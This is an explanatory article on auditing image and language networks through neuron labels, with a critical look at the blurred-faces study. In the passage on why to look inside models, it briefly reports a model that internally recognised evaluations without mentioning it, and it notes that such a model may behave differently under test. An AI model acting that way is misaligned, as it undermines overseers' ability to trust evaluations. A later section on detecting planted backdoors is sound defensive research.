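# Auditing neural networks with labelled neurons and human inspection

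## What it means to audit a network through its neurons

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples rather than from rules written by a person. It consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which takes in numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number. Auditing a network through its neurons means working out what individual neurons respond to, describing it in words, and using those descriptions to look for things the network has learned that its developers did not intend or know about. Researchers first did this with image classifiers and now also do it with language models.

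In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues called their approach "quantitative and qualitative, human-in-the loop auditing". Their program, MILAN, wrote a short description of each neuron. They searched and counted the descriptions, then visually inspected the neurons the search found.

### A neuron that detects airplanes

The image classifier studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) is a useful example for explaining the basic ideas. It is a VGG-16 network, small by current standards, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "runway". It has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 neurons. A neuron in a convolutional layer (also called a channel or unit) is a filter that the network slides across the photograph. For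 each patch of the picture, it outputs one number, its activation, which is high when the patch contains the pattern that training has tuned the filter to detect. A whole photograph therefore produces a grid of activations, and the highest activation is a fair summary of whether the pattern appears anywhere in the photograph.

An activation by itself means very little. If neuron 150 outputs a 30 on some photograph, an auditor has learned nothing until they know which other photographs make it do the same. So researchers run a large collection of images through the network and record what every neuron does. That collection is the probing dataset, and it need not be the data that trained the network. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly form its exemplar set. In symbols, if f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, the exemplar set is

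E_i = {x : f_i(x) > η_i},

where η_i is a threshold chosen separately for each neuron. Taken over all possible inputs this set would be enormous, so Hernandez and colleagues keep only the 15 images that activate the neuron most, and mark in each one the regions where its activation lies in the neuron's top 1 percent.

A label is a word or short description of what the exemplars share. The label of neuron 150 is "airplane", which Bau and colleagues assigned automatically. They used a second vision model to outline 1,825 known concepts in the probing images, then labelled each neuron with the concept whose outlines best overlapped its active regions. For neuron 150 the overlap (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together) was 9.0 percent, which is low but above their 4 percent cutoff for a match. A separate test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object,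 gave stronger evidence for the label. A simple threshold on the neuron's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from all other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The training data contained no airplane label. It had scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar", some with no airplane in view. The network developed an airplane detector as a by-product of learning to tell those scenes from others, and labelling the neuron revealed the detector.

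### From activations to findings

An audit puts these pieces in order:

1. Record every neuron's activations on the probing dataset.
2. Label the neurons from their exemplar sets.
3. Search the labels for words of interest, or count them.
4. Inspect the neurons that the search or count has flagged, by having a person look at their exemplars.
5. Test whether the flagged neurons affect what the network does, usually by switching them off.

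Recording, counting and switching off are quantitative, while inspection is qualitative because a person looks at pictures or passages and judges what they have in common. Labelling is a bit of both, because the result is language but a program picks the words by maximising a score.

Counting labelled neurons gives an overview of a network that inspecting them one at a time does not. In the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found detectors for 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. But mistakes in the labels carry over into the count. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the descriptions produced by their method, MILAN, are "partial" and potentially "noisy", and they print some of the failures. MILAN gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron whose exemplars a human annotator had described as yellow and green animals, food,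 instruments and objects. An auditor counting food detectors would have included it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, so a person still needs to check the labels against the neurons.

One person cannot realistically inspect every neuron, however. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. At a minute each, inspecting them all would take one person close to four years of full-time work. The labels are meant to reduce that to a number a person can manage, and they can do so even if many of them are wrong, as long as the neurons that matter are among those flagged.

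That still leaves open whether the network uses a neuron at all. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raised this objection to the labelling method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). The paper argues that few neurons match any concept well. Its more serious point for an auditor is that a match does not show that removing the neuron would change how the network handles the concept. This seems right as an objection to labels on their own.

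Bau and colleagues tested whether the scene classifier relied on particular neurons by forcing their output to zero and leaving the rest of the network alone, a procedure called ablation. Removing the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" cut the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Those four neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The audit needed labels to identify what the neurons detect and ablation to show that the classifier uses them.

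In language models, what activates a neuron can be very different from what the neuron then does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might prepare a capital letter for the next word or it might count sentences, and a label that mentions only full stops fits both. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found an actual case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes the model toward the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automatic description of when it activates does not mention John.

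### Why look inside at all

Auditing a network through its neurons takes a lot of work. The obvious alternative, testing the network's answers, is indispensable but finds only the failures that the test inputs trigger.

An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues shows that testing a network on held-out images can easily miss a failure. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of object and wrote the object's correct name in the corner of half the training images. A network that relies on these captions will also do well on images held back from the same collection, because they are captioned in the same way. The weakness appeared only when the researchers put a random, usually wrong, name on every test image. Accuracy was then 58.8 percent, compared with 69.9 percent on images without the misleading text. Researchers would need to suspect that the network relied on the captions before they could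 design this test.

An audit of neurons can reveal that a network detects text before anyone has seen it make a mistake, because a text-detecting neuron responds to a photograph with a correct caption just as well as to one with a wrong caption. In this network, MILAN labelled 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as related to text, a large share for a classifier meant to recognise objects.

Auditing a network through its neurons can reveal a feature only if the probing dataset contains it, since otherwise the neuron has nothing to respond to. When Hernandez and colleagues looked for face detectors in classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces, they drew the exemplars only from unblurred photographs. Blurred photographs could hardly have shown a response to a clear face. The auditor therefore still depends on the choice of inputs, but no longer needs an input on which the feature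 leads to a wrong answer, which is usually harder to find.

Another reason to look inside language models is that their outputs may be a poor guide to what produced them. OpenAI motivated its work on neurons by noting that biased heuristics or deception might be hard to detect from a model's outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a roughly similar case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its deployment. The auditors used a tool that translates the model's internal activations into text, and found instances in which the model internally treated a conversation as an evaluation but didn't mention this in its written output. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. The tool reads whole vectors of activations rather than single neurons, so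 the case supports inspecting a model's internals in general more than it supports using neuron labels.

### What counts as unexpected

In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Evan Hernandez described auditing as checking whether a model has learned something its developer "would not have expected it to know". Such an audit therefore depends on what the developer expected and why.

An auditor has the strongest reason to expect that a network won't detect something when someone has deliberately removed it from the training data. Blurred faces are the standard example. People blurred them to keep personal information out of the trained models, but Hernandez and colleagues still found neurons selective for faces. In such cases, the auditor knows which words to search for in the neuron labels, and each confirmed match is at least prima facie evidence that the precaution fell short.

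A spurious feature is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it, like the captions in the corner or the green grass that tends to surround cows. Nobody tried to remove it, and often nobody noticed it. Whether a neuron detects a spurious feature depends on a judgement about which reasons are valid for the task, and that judgement cannot come from the network. For example, a snow detector is sensible in a network that recognises ski resorts, but it would be worrying in one that tells dog breeds apart.

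An auditor can avoid some of that judgement by comparing the network with a reference model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a finetuned language model, one trained further on narrower data, with its counterpart in the original model. Shone and Dunlap tested this on models with deliberately planted faults, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The comparison needs no list of suspect words, but the reference model must be trustworthy, because a fault that both models share will not show up as a difference. Many of the differences will also be harmless, since finetuning is meant to change the model.

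### From hand inspection to automatic labels

People did the early labelling. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed paid online workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated each neuron, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the segments that did not fit. For around 60 percent of the neurons in each layer, the theme covered more than three quarters of the images. Three years later, Bau and colleagues automated the naming with Network Dissection, which matched neurons against a fixed dictionary of visual concepts. They acknowledged that a neuron scores badly if it responds to something missing from the dictionary, however clear its pattern is to a human. In 2022, MILAN replaced the dictionary with a model trained on some 60,000 descriptions that people had written for 20,000 neurons. It could produce phrases as specific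 as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2, and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. A year later Choi and colleagues described all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each, and their descriptions scored slightly better than human-written ones on their automatic measure. By then much of the field had switched from labelling neurons to labelling the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as many rarely active features. Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 opinion began to shift back toward neurons. Arora,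 Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's workings as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for tangled neurons. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published an atlas of neurons that they consider concisely describable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

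## How neurons get their labels

Most labelling methods start from a neuron's exemplar set. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* sets the threshold for that set relative to the neuron's own activations, so every neuron gets 15 images with highlighted regions, even one that responds to nothing in particular. A labeller will usually write a label for that neuron too.

The methods differ in how they turn highlighted regions into words, and this determines which words can appear in an auditor's search.

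### Matching neurons against a list of concepts

Network Dissection, the 2017 method of Bau and colleagues, takes its fixed list of concepts from a dataset called Broden. Broden merges several collections of images in which objects, parts, materials, textures and colours are annotated, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset. It then enlarges each grid of activations to the size of its image and marks the pixels above the threshold. As in the airplane example, the label is the concept whose annotated pixels best overlap the marked ones.

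If M_k(x) is the region marked for neuron k in image x, and L_c(x) is the region annotated for concept c, the overlap is

IoU_{k,c} = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the annotations for "lamp" cover 3,000, and the two share 400. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 11 percent. Even if every marked pixel lay on a lamp, the IoU would be only 33 percent, because the marked regions are the neuron's strongest half percent of positions and can't cover all the lamps. A cutoff of 4 percent is therefore stricter than it sounds.

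Bau and colleagues asked online workers whether each label described most of a neuron's exemplar regions. They counted only neurons that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to simple colours and textures, and Broden has too few labels for these.

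A neuron that responds to something missing from the list gets either no label or the name of a listed concept that overlaps with it. One AlexNet neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk". An auditor who read that label would think the neuron detects street markings, and an auditor searching for line detectors would miss it. To add "horizontal lines" to the list, someone would have to outline horizontal lines in many images. Compositional Explanations, a 2020 extension, creates more labels by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not", but it still uses only the concepts on the list.

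### Learning to describe neurons from people

MILAN learned from human descriptions of neurons in seven image networks, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Hernandez and colleagues showed each neuron's exemplar set to three online workers, who each summarised in one sentence what the highlighted regions contained. Each description took about 30 seconds and earned the worker 8 cents.

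The three descriptions could differ a lot. For one AlexNet neuron, the workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three could fairly describe the same pictures, but a search for "whiskers" would find only the first.

The researchers trained two models on the descriptions. The first is a captioning model, which takes the 15 images with their highlighted regions and estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E with the description d. The second works on text alone. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description d for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description that maximises

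log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the exemplars. Subtracting the second favours descriptions that people rarely use, so a generic phrase has to fit the exemplars considerably better than a specific one to score higher.

Hernandez and colleagues introduce their method with a neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Here are three candidate descriptions for such a neuron, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

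| Candidate | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.06 | 0.0001 | −2.81 | **−0.97** | 6.40 |
| "animals grass near" | 0.0005 | 0.00000001 | −7.60 | −3.92 | **10.82** |

With λ = 0, the captioning model alone determines the label, which is "animals" because the word is common and accurate. With λ = 0.2, the label is "grass near animals" because it fits almost as well and is far less common. With λ = 1, the label is a jumble that almost nobody would write. Hernandez and colleagues had this problem with the unweighted formula, which discouraged ordinary words like "the" and produced clumsy text. They therefore chose a small λ and considered only 50 candidates that were already likely under the captioning model.

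To measure accuracy, the researchers trained MILAN on all the networks but one and compared its labels for the remaining network with the human descriptions. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are in context and gives closer matches higher scores. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four held-out networks, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25 and Compositional Explanations no more than 0.03. The captioning model alone scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so the second term raised the score on every network, though by only 0.01 on one.

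These scores are low, but the human descriptions agreed with each other even less, averaging between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network. One plausible reason is that a model trained on thousands of descriptions settles on typical wording, while individual people vary in theirs. The scores therefore can't be used to tell how often a label is right, and Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison mainly as a sanity check.

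The published failures are more informative for an auditor:

- **Wrong object.** The "noodle dishes" mentioned earlier were brass instruments, which MILAN had apparently not learned to recognise.
- **Vague description.** It wrote "similar color patterns" for a neuron whose exemplars a person had described as "sea life".
- **Context instead of content.** It wrote "athletes" where the highlighted regions showed the crowd.
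- **Missing half.** It left out the cupcakes when describing a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

A word search can miss a neuron if its label is vague or leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. A label that names the wrong object can cause the same problem, and it can also make the search return an unrelated neuron. A person inspecting the results can rule out the unrelated neuron but won't see the neurons that the search missed.

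MILAN's vocabulary also limits what a search can find. Across the held-out neurons, it used about 1,000 different words and averaged 2.7 words per label, whereas people used about 4,600 and averaged 4.5. An auditor searching for a precise term may therefore have to try the plainer words MILAN would have used.

### Replacing annotators with an image-text model

Collecting human descriptions is slow, and a labeller trained on them may do badly on networks for unfamiliar tasks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids collecting descriptions by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into vectors. CLIP's training on a very large number of captioned images pushed each image's vector toward its caption's vector, so the similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector measures how well the text fits the image.

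CLIP-Dissect needs the network, a set of unannotated images, and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. The method scores how well each word fits each image, then records how strongly the neuron activates on each image. It labels the neuron with the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations.

The obvious way to compare the two patterns, cosine similarity, works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got their best results with a score that resembles MILAN's objective but needs no training:

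score(t) = log E[p(t | B)] − λ log p(t).

Here t is a word and B is the set of images that truly represent what the neuron responds to. Nobody knows exactly where that set ends, so the method gives each image x a probability of belonging to it, p(x ∈ B), which falls gradually from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero after that. The expected fit of the word is then a product over all the images:

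E[p(t | B)] = Π_x [1 + p(x ∈ B)(p(t | x) − 1)].

An image outside the top hundred contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the score unchanged. An image that is almost certainly in the top hundred contributes roughly p(t | x), the probability CLIP assigns to the word for that image, so a poor fit on even a few top images lowers the word's score a lot. The second term, p(t), is the word's average fit across all neurons in the layer. As in MILAN, it penalises words that would suit almost any neuron.

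Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on neurons whose correct labels they knew. Each neuron in the output layer of a classifier stands for one class, so its label should be the class name. Given a list of the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect chose the right one for 95 percent of these neurons in one network, compared with 15.9 percent for cosine similarity. This test was easy because the right answer was always on the list. Two evaluators also judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons, mostly from inside two networks. On average, they found that 65.5 percent of the labels matched, counting a partial match as half.

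The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in under 4 minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than 4 hours. An auditor can add a suspect term by editing a text file, without outlining anything in an image.

CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that appears in none of the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng ran it on a collection without any dogs or birds, and it still gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 output neurons for dog breeds and the correct species to 22 of 59 for birds. One heron neuron got its label from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which both the classifier and CLIP presumably treat as somewhat similar to herons. The probing dataset therefore doesn't always have to contain the feature, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because most of the breeds and species were still wrong.

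Unlike Network Dissection and MILAN, CLIP-Dissect ignores where in an image a neuron fires, because it uses the neuron's average activation over the whole image. It labelled one early neuron "zebra" when the neuron was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. It also missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. Such mistakes are a problem in an audit for spurious features, where the auditor often wants to know whether a neuron responds to an object or to its surroundings.

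The labels still come from a list, although a much longer one. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a list only as a starting point. A language model receives some concepts with their scores for the neuron and tries to propose a better one. An image generator then draws five pictures of this concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in a broader one, which is scored the same way. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label. In one case, the starting list gave "pool table", the rounds led to "weightlifting", and the summary step produced "physical exercise".

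On average, about a quarter of LINE's labels were concepts missing from the starting list. LINE also beat CLIP-Dissect on a benchmark that generates pictures of each label and checks whether they activate the neuron more than other images do. That benchmark favours LINE, because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how closely a neuron's activations follow each image's similarity to the label. LINE did best on the networks trained to recognise objects, but an earlier method, Describe-and-Dissect, beat it on both networks trained on scenes. So LINE looks like an improvement, but probably a smaller one than its scores on the first benchmark suggest.

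### Labelling neurons in language models

For a language model, the exemplars are passages of text. The model processes a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. A second language model can read the passages that activate a neuron most and describe what they have in common, so no separate captioning model is needed.

To label the neurons of GPT-2 with GPT-4, OpenAI researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation, written as a column of tokens with a number beside each one. This format makes the text hard to follow. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) instead gave the labeller the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most activating tokens, which shortened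 the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Human ratings of the labels rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 wrote them, but the format made no significant difference with GPT-4.

A widely used set of neuron labels is the database for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Each neuron has two labels, because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The activation is a product,

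φ(z) = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z),

where z is the vector that the neuron receives, w₁ and w₂ are learned weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones toward zero. The first factor acts roughly as a gate, while the second usually determines the sign. One neuron is strongly positive on mentions of the east, as in "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. A single exemplar set would have mixed the two or missed one of them.

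The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Collect exemplars.** Choi and colleagues ran about a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text through the model, and kept the passages with the most positive and most negative activations for each neuron.
2. **Propose labels.** A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, read 10 to 20 of these passages with the activating tokens highlighted and wrote a label. It did this 25 times for each sign of each neuron, with a varying selection of passages.
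3. **Score the labels.** Another model used each label to predict the neuron's activations on passages that the labeller had not seen. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
4. **Keep the best label.**

Candidate labels for the same neuron can differ widely. For one neuron in the last layer, GPT-4o-mini proposed "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something", which scored 0.08. The winning label, which scored 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The neuron responds to spelling, but several of the candidates described a meaning instead.

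Like MILAN, the pipeline produces many candidate labels and has to reject generic ones. MILAN penalises common descriptions, while Choi and colleagues include 5 random passages among the 25 used for scoring, since a broad label will predict activation on random text where there is none. Their method should be better at rejecting labels that are specific but wrong, because it tests each label against the neuron's activations, whereas MILAN's penalty depends only on how people usually describe neurons.

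Choi and colleagues also finetuned their labeller, GPT-4o-mini, on the best of its own labels, chosen from 50 it had written for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the finetuned one achieved in 50. Asking the labeller to reason step by step lowered the labels' scores, perhaps because the candidates became less varied.

Automatic labels scored 0.61 on 100 neurons, compared with 0.55 for labels written by a human expert. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a label after seeing its score. The model that computed the scores had been trained on labels in the automatic style, which may have favored the automatic labels. With a scoring model that had no such training, they kept a smaller lead (0.38 to 0.34).

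### What the labeller gets to see

Since 2024, labels seem to have improved mainly because labellers were given different evidence about the neuron, and less because the labellers themselves got stronger. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models available, scored little better than labels by the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to human labels. They had tuned their prompt for Llama, which may have held Claude back. Newer models now do some of the labelling. For example, the website Neuronpedia publishes labels by GPT-5 for internal features of GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models. One of these labels is "mentions of race and racial-group topics", which is the kind that an auditor checking for bias would search for.

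Paulo and colleagues also compared two ways of labelling features from sparse autoencoders, using either the passages that activated a feature most strongly or passages from the whole range of activations. Labels based on the strongest activations were short and specific but failed to predict weaker ones. Labels based on the whole range covered more, but some were too vague to be useful. The same problem applies to neurons. An auditor may prefer specific labels because they are easier to search, but risks overlooking what a neuron does when it is only moderately active. The Transluce labels carry this risk because they are based on the strongest activations.

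Labels written from activating passages also leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mostly on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would reveal alone.

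They tested two ways of labelling by output. The first multiplies the neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The neuron most directly promotes the tokens with the highest results and suppresses those with the lowest, and a language model summarises these tokens. The second sets the neuron's activation to a high value on random text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Either method should help with cases like the Llama neuron that pushes the model toward "John".

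Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these output-based labels with Transluce's on a sample of 2,560 neurons. They asked a language model to write some sentences that should activate the neuron according to its label, and some that should not. With Transluce's labels, the first group activated the neuron more in 89.8 percent of cases, compared with 71 to 74 percent for the output-based labels. The output-based labels did better when the researchers amplified a neuron and asked a model to recognise the resulting text from the label. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best overall, although Transluce's were still slightly better at predicting which inputs activate a neuron.

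Output-based labels also need little or no probing data, so they could help an auditor find features that respond to rare inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 that a large dataset had never activated. They used output-based labels and tokens to write new inputs for these features. The new inputs activated 62 percent of these features in the model's main stream of information, but only 9 percent of those in the layers that contain the neurons.

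Several papers base labels on more than activating passages. In *ADAG* (2026), the labeller writes separate descriptions of the text that activates a neuron and the continuations the neuron contributes to. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) starts from a neuron's weights and produces one description of at most 50 words for positive activations and another for negative ones. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) labels small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B together. Its labeller receives up to 100 passages with the model's three most likely next tokens before and after the researchers switch the group off, and describes what changes. The label therefore also gives an auditor a first account of the neurons' effect, which leaves less to find out by ablation later.

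A more radical approach uses no activating passages at labelling time. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) finetuned a language model to take a feature's vector as if it were a word in the prompt and write a description of what activates the feature. A finetuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B described the features of the original Llama-3.1-8B better than a finetuned model from another family did, and at least as well as the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It is unclear whether the method would work for neurons, because Li and colleagues trained and tested it on sparse-autoencoder features and reported that early attempts with vectors from other parts of the model worked poorly. The training descriptions also came from an ordinary pipeline that used activating passages, so the finetuned model may have learned to miss the same things as that pipeline.

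Auditors often group labels before reading them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of how that model handles ethical questions, does this with the Transluce labels. GPT-4o-mini shortens each label, a second model turns the results into vectors, an algorithm groups similar vectors, and GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group. The original labels have scores based on real activations, but nobody tests the titles against any neuron. An auditor can use a title to decide where to look, but should check the individual labels and exemplars before counting the group as evidence.

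## The blurred-faces audit, from counting labels to inspecting neurons

Once every neuron has a label, an auditor can search the labels. In a short section of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues did this to find out whether blurring the faces in a training set stops image classifiers from learning to detect faces. They concluded that blurring reduces the number of face detectors but doesn't eliminate them. There is good evidence that some face detectors remain, but the evidence that blurring reduces their number is weaker than it looks.

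### The blurred photographs

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and only three of them are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in photographs from the other categories, for example sitting on chairs or walking dogs. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, counted 562,626 faces in the dataset, spread over 17 percent of its 1.4 million photographs.

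To find the faces, the researchers ran Amazon's face detector on every photograph and paid online workers to correct the boxes. They enlarged each box slightly, blurred its contents and smoothed the edges of the blurred area. They then trained 15 network designs on the original photographs, on the blurred ones, and on a third version with a flat grey patch over each face. Blurring lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 70.0 percent to 69.4 percent.

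Hernandez and colleagues treat blurring as a way to keep personal information out of trained models, but Yang and colleagues wanted to protect the people who appear, often without knowing it, in ImageNet, which is public. A neuron that responds to faces in general doesn't undo that protection, since it doesn't identify anyone. The audit is better understood as a test of the natural assumption that a network trained without clear faces won't learn to detect them.

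### Searching the labels for faces

Hernandez and colleagues compared 12 classifiers that Yang's team had trained on blurred photographs ("blurred networks") with classifiers of the same designs trained on ordinary ImageNet. They got the ordinary classifiers from torchvision, a public library of ready-trained networks. They used MILAN to label the same subset of convolutional neurons in both kinds of network, then inspected by hand every neuron whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". For both kinds of network, they used exemplars from unblurred photographs only.

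They reported 213 neurons selective for human faces across the ordinary networks and 142 across the blurred ones, a drop of a third.

It is unclear whether these are the numbers before or after inspection. The paper's appendices don't cover the audit, so there is no record of how many flagged neurons the researchers rejected. Some must have had nothing to do with human faces, because MILAN also writes labels like "dog noses". The totals are probably what remained after inspection. ImageNet has 118 breeds of dog, so 213 matches in 12 networks, or about 18 per network, would be surprisingly few if they included all the neurons for dog faces. But this is a guess, and only the number of rejections would have shown directly how often the search flagged the wrong neurons.

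A search for "face" also matches "surface", and a search for "head" matches "headlights". People used both "surface" and "headlights" when describing neurons for the MILAN project. An auditor can avoid these false matches by searching for whole words only, but then has to add "faces" and "heads" to the list. Inspecting the neurons that the search returns will rule out the false matches anyway, but it won't find a face neuron labelled "people", "portrait" or "hair".

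### Neurons for particular kinds of face

While inspecting the face neurons of the blurred networks, Hernandez and colleagues noticed that several seemed to respond more strongly to particular kinds of face. They show two examples, one that appears to respond more strongly to female faces and one to Asian faces. None of the five search words concerns sex or ethnicity, so the search could not have singled out these neurons, and a person had to look at the images to notice the pattern.

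The researchers described this finding with varying confidence. In MIT News, Hernandez called it a hypothesis, which is all the evidence supports. In the paper, the researchers wrote in a caption that the neurons respond "preferentially (but not exclusively)" to certain groups, but concluded in the main text that blurring does not prevent networks from extracting "highly specific features for these attributes". The strongest claim is in the abstract of Hernandez's thesis, which mentions neurons "sensitive to protected categories like race and gender".

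Each judgement rests on only about 15 photographs. If women and men are equally common in the photographs and a neuron has no preference between them, it will still have 11 or more women among its 15 exemplars about 6 percent of the time. Among 142 such neurons, about 8 would look like detectors of female faces by chance. Thirteen or more women would be much better evidence, since only about one such neuron in 270 would reach that by chance. The real risk of error is probably higher than these figures suggest, because a neuron's exemplars can share a hairstyle, make-up or clothing style, and the neuron could be detecting any of these instead.

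Another problem is that the exemplars show only a neuron's strongest responses. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also criticises basing labels on these. A neuron whose top 15 photographs all show women might respond almost as strongly to men, but an auditor couldn't tell from the exemplars. To check, the auditor could run a large set of faces with recorded sex and ethnicity through the network and compare the neuron's average activation for each group.

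The audit also doesn't show that the classifiers use these neurons, since a neuron can respond to faces without affecting any prediction. Hernandez and colleagues asked how far blurring reduces "models' reliance on images of humans", but they did not test the effect of switching off the face neurons, as they did with text-detecting neurons in another experiment in the same paper. If someone does, objects that people hold or wear near their faces would be a good place to look for an effect. Yang and colleagues found that blurring lowered accuracy by almost 9 percentage points on both masks and harmonicas, counting an answer as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses.

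### How a network can learn faces from blurred photographs

The blurring missed some faces, so Hernandez was not quite right to tell MIT News that the blurred networks "have never seen a human face before". Yang and colleagues checked 50 photographs from each of 20 categories that they expected to be difficult. They found 19 faces that were still missed after the workers' corrections, all in categories with many people, such as volleyball and maypole. The rate for ImageNet as a whole must be much lower than in those categories, but if only 1 percent of all the faces were missed, the blurred networks were trained on more than 5,000 clear ones.

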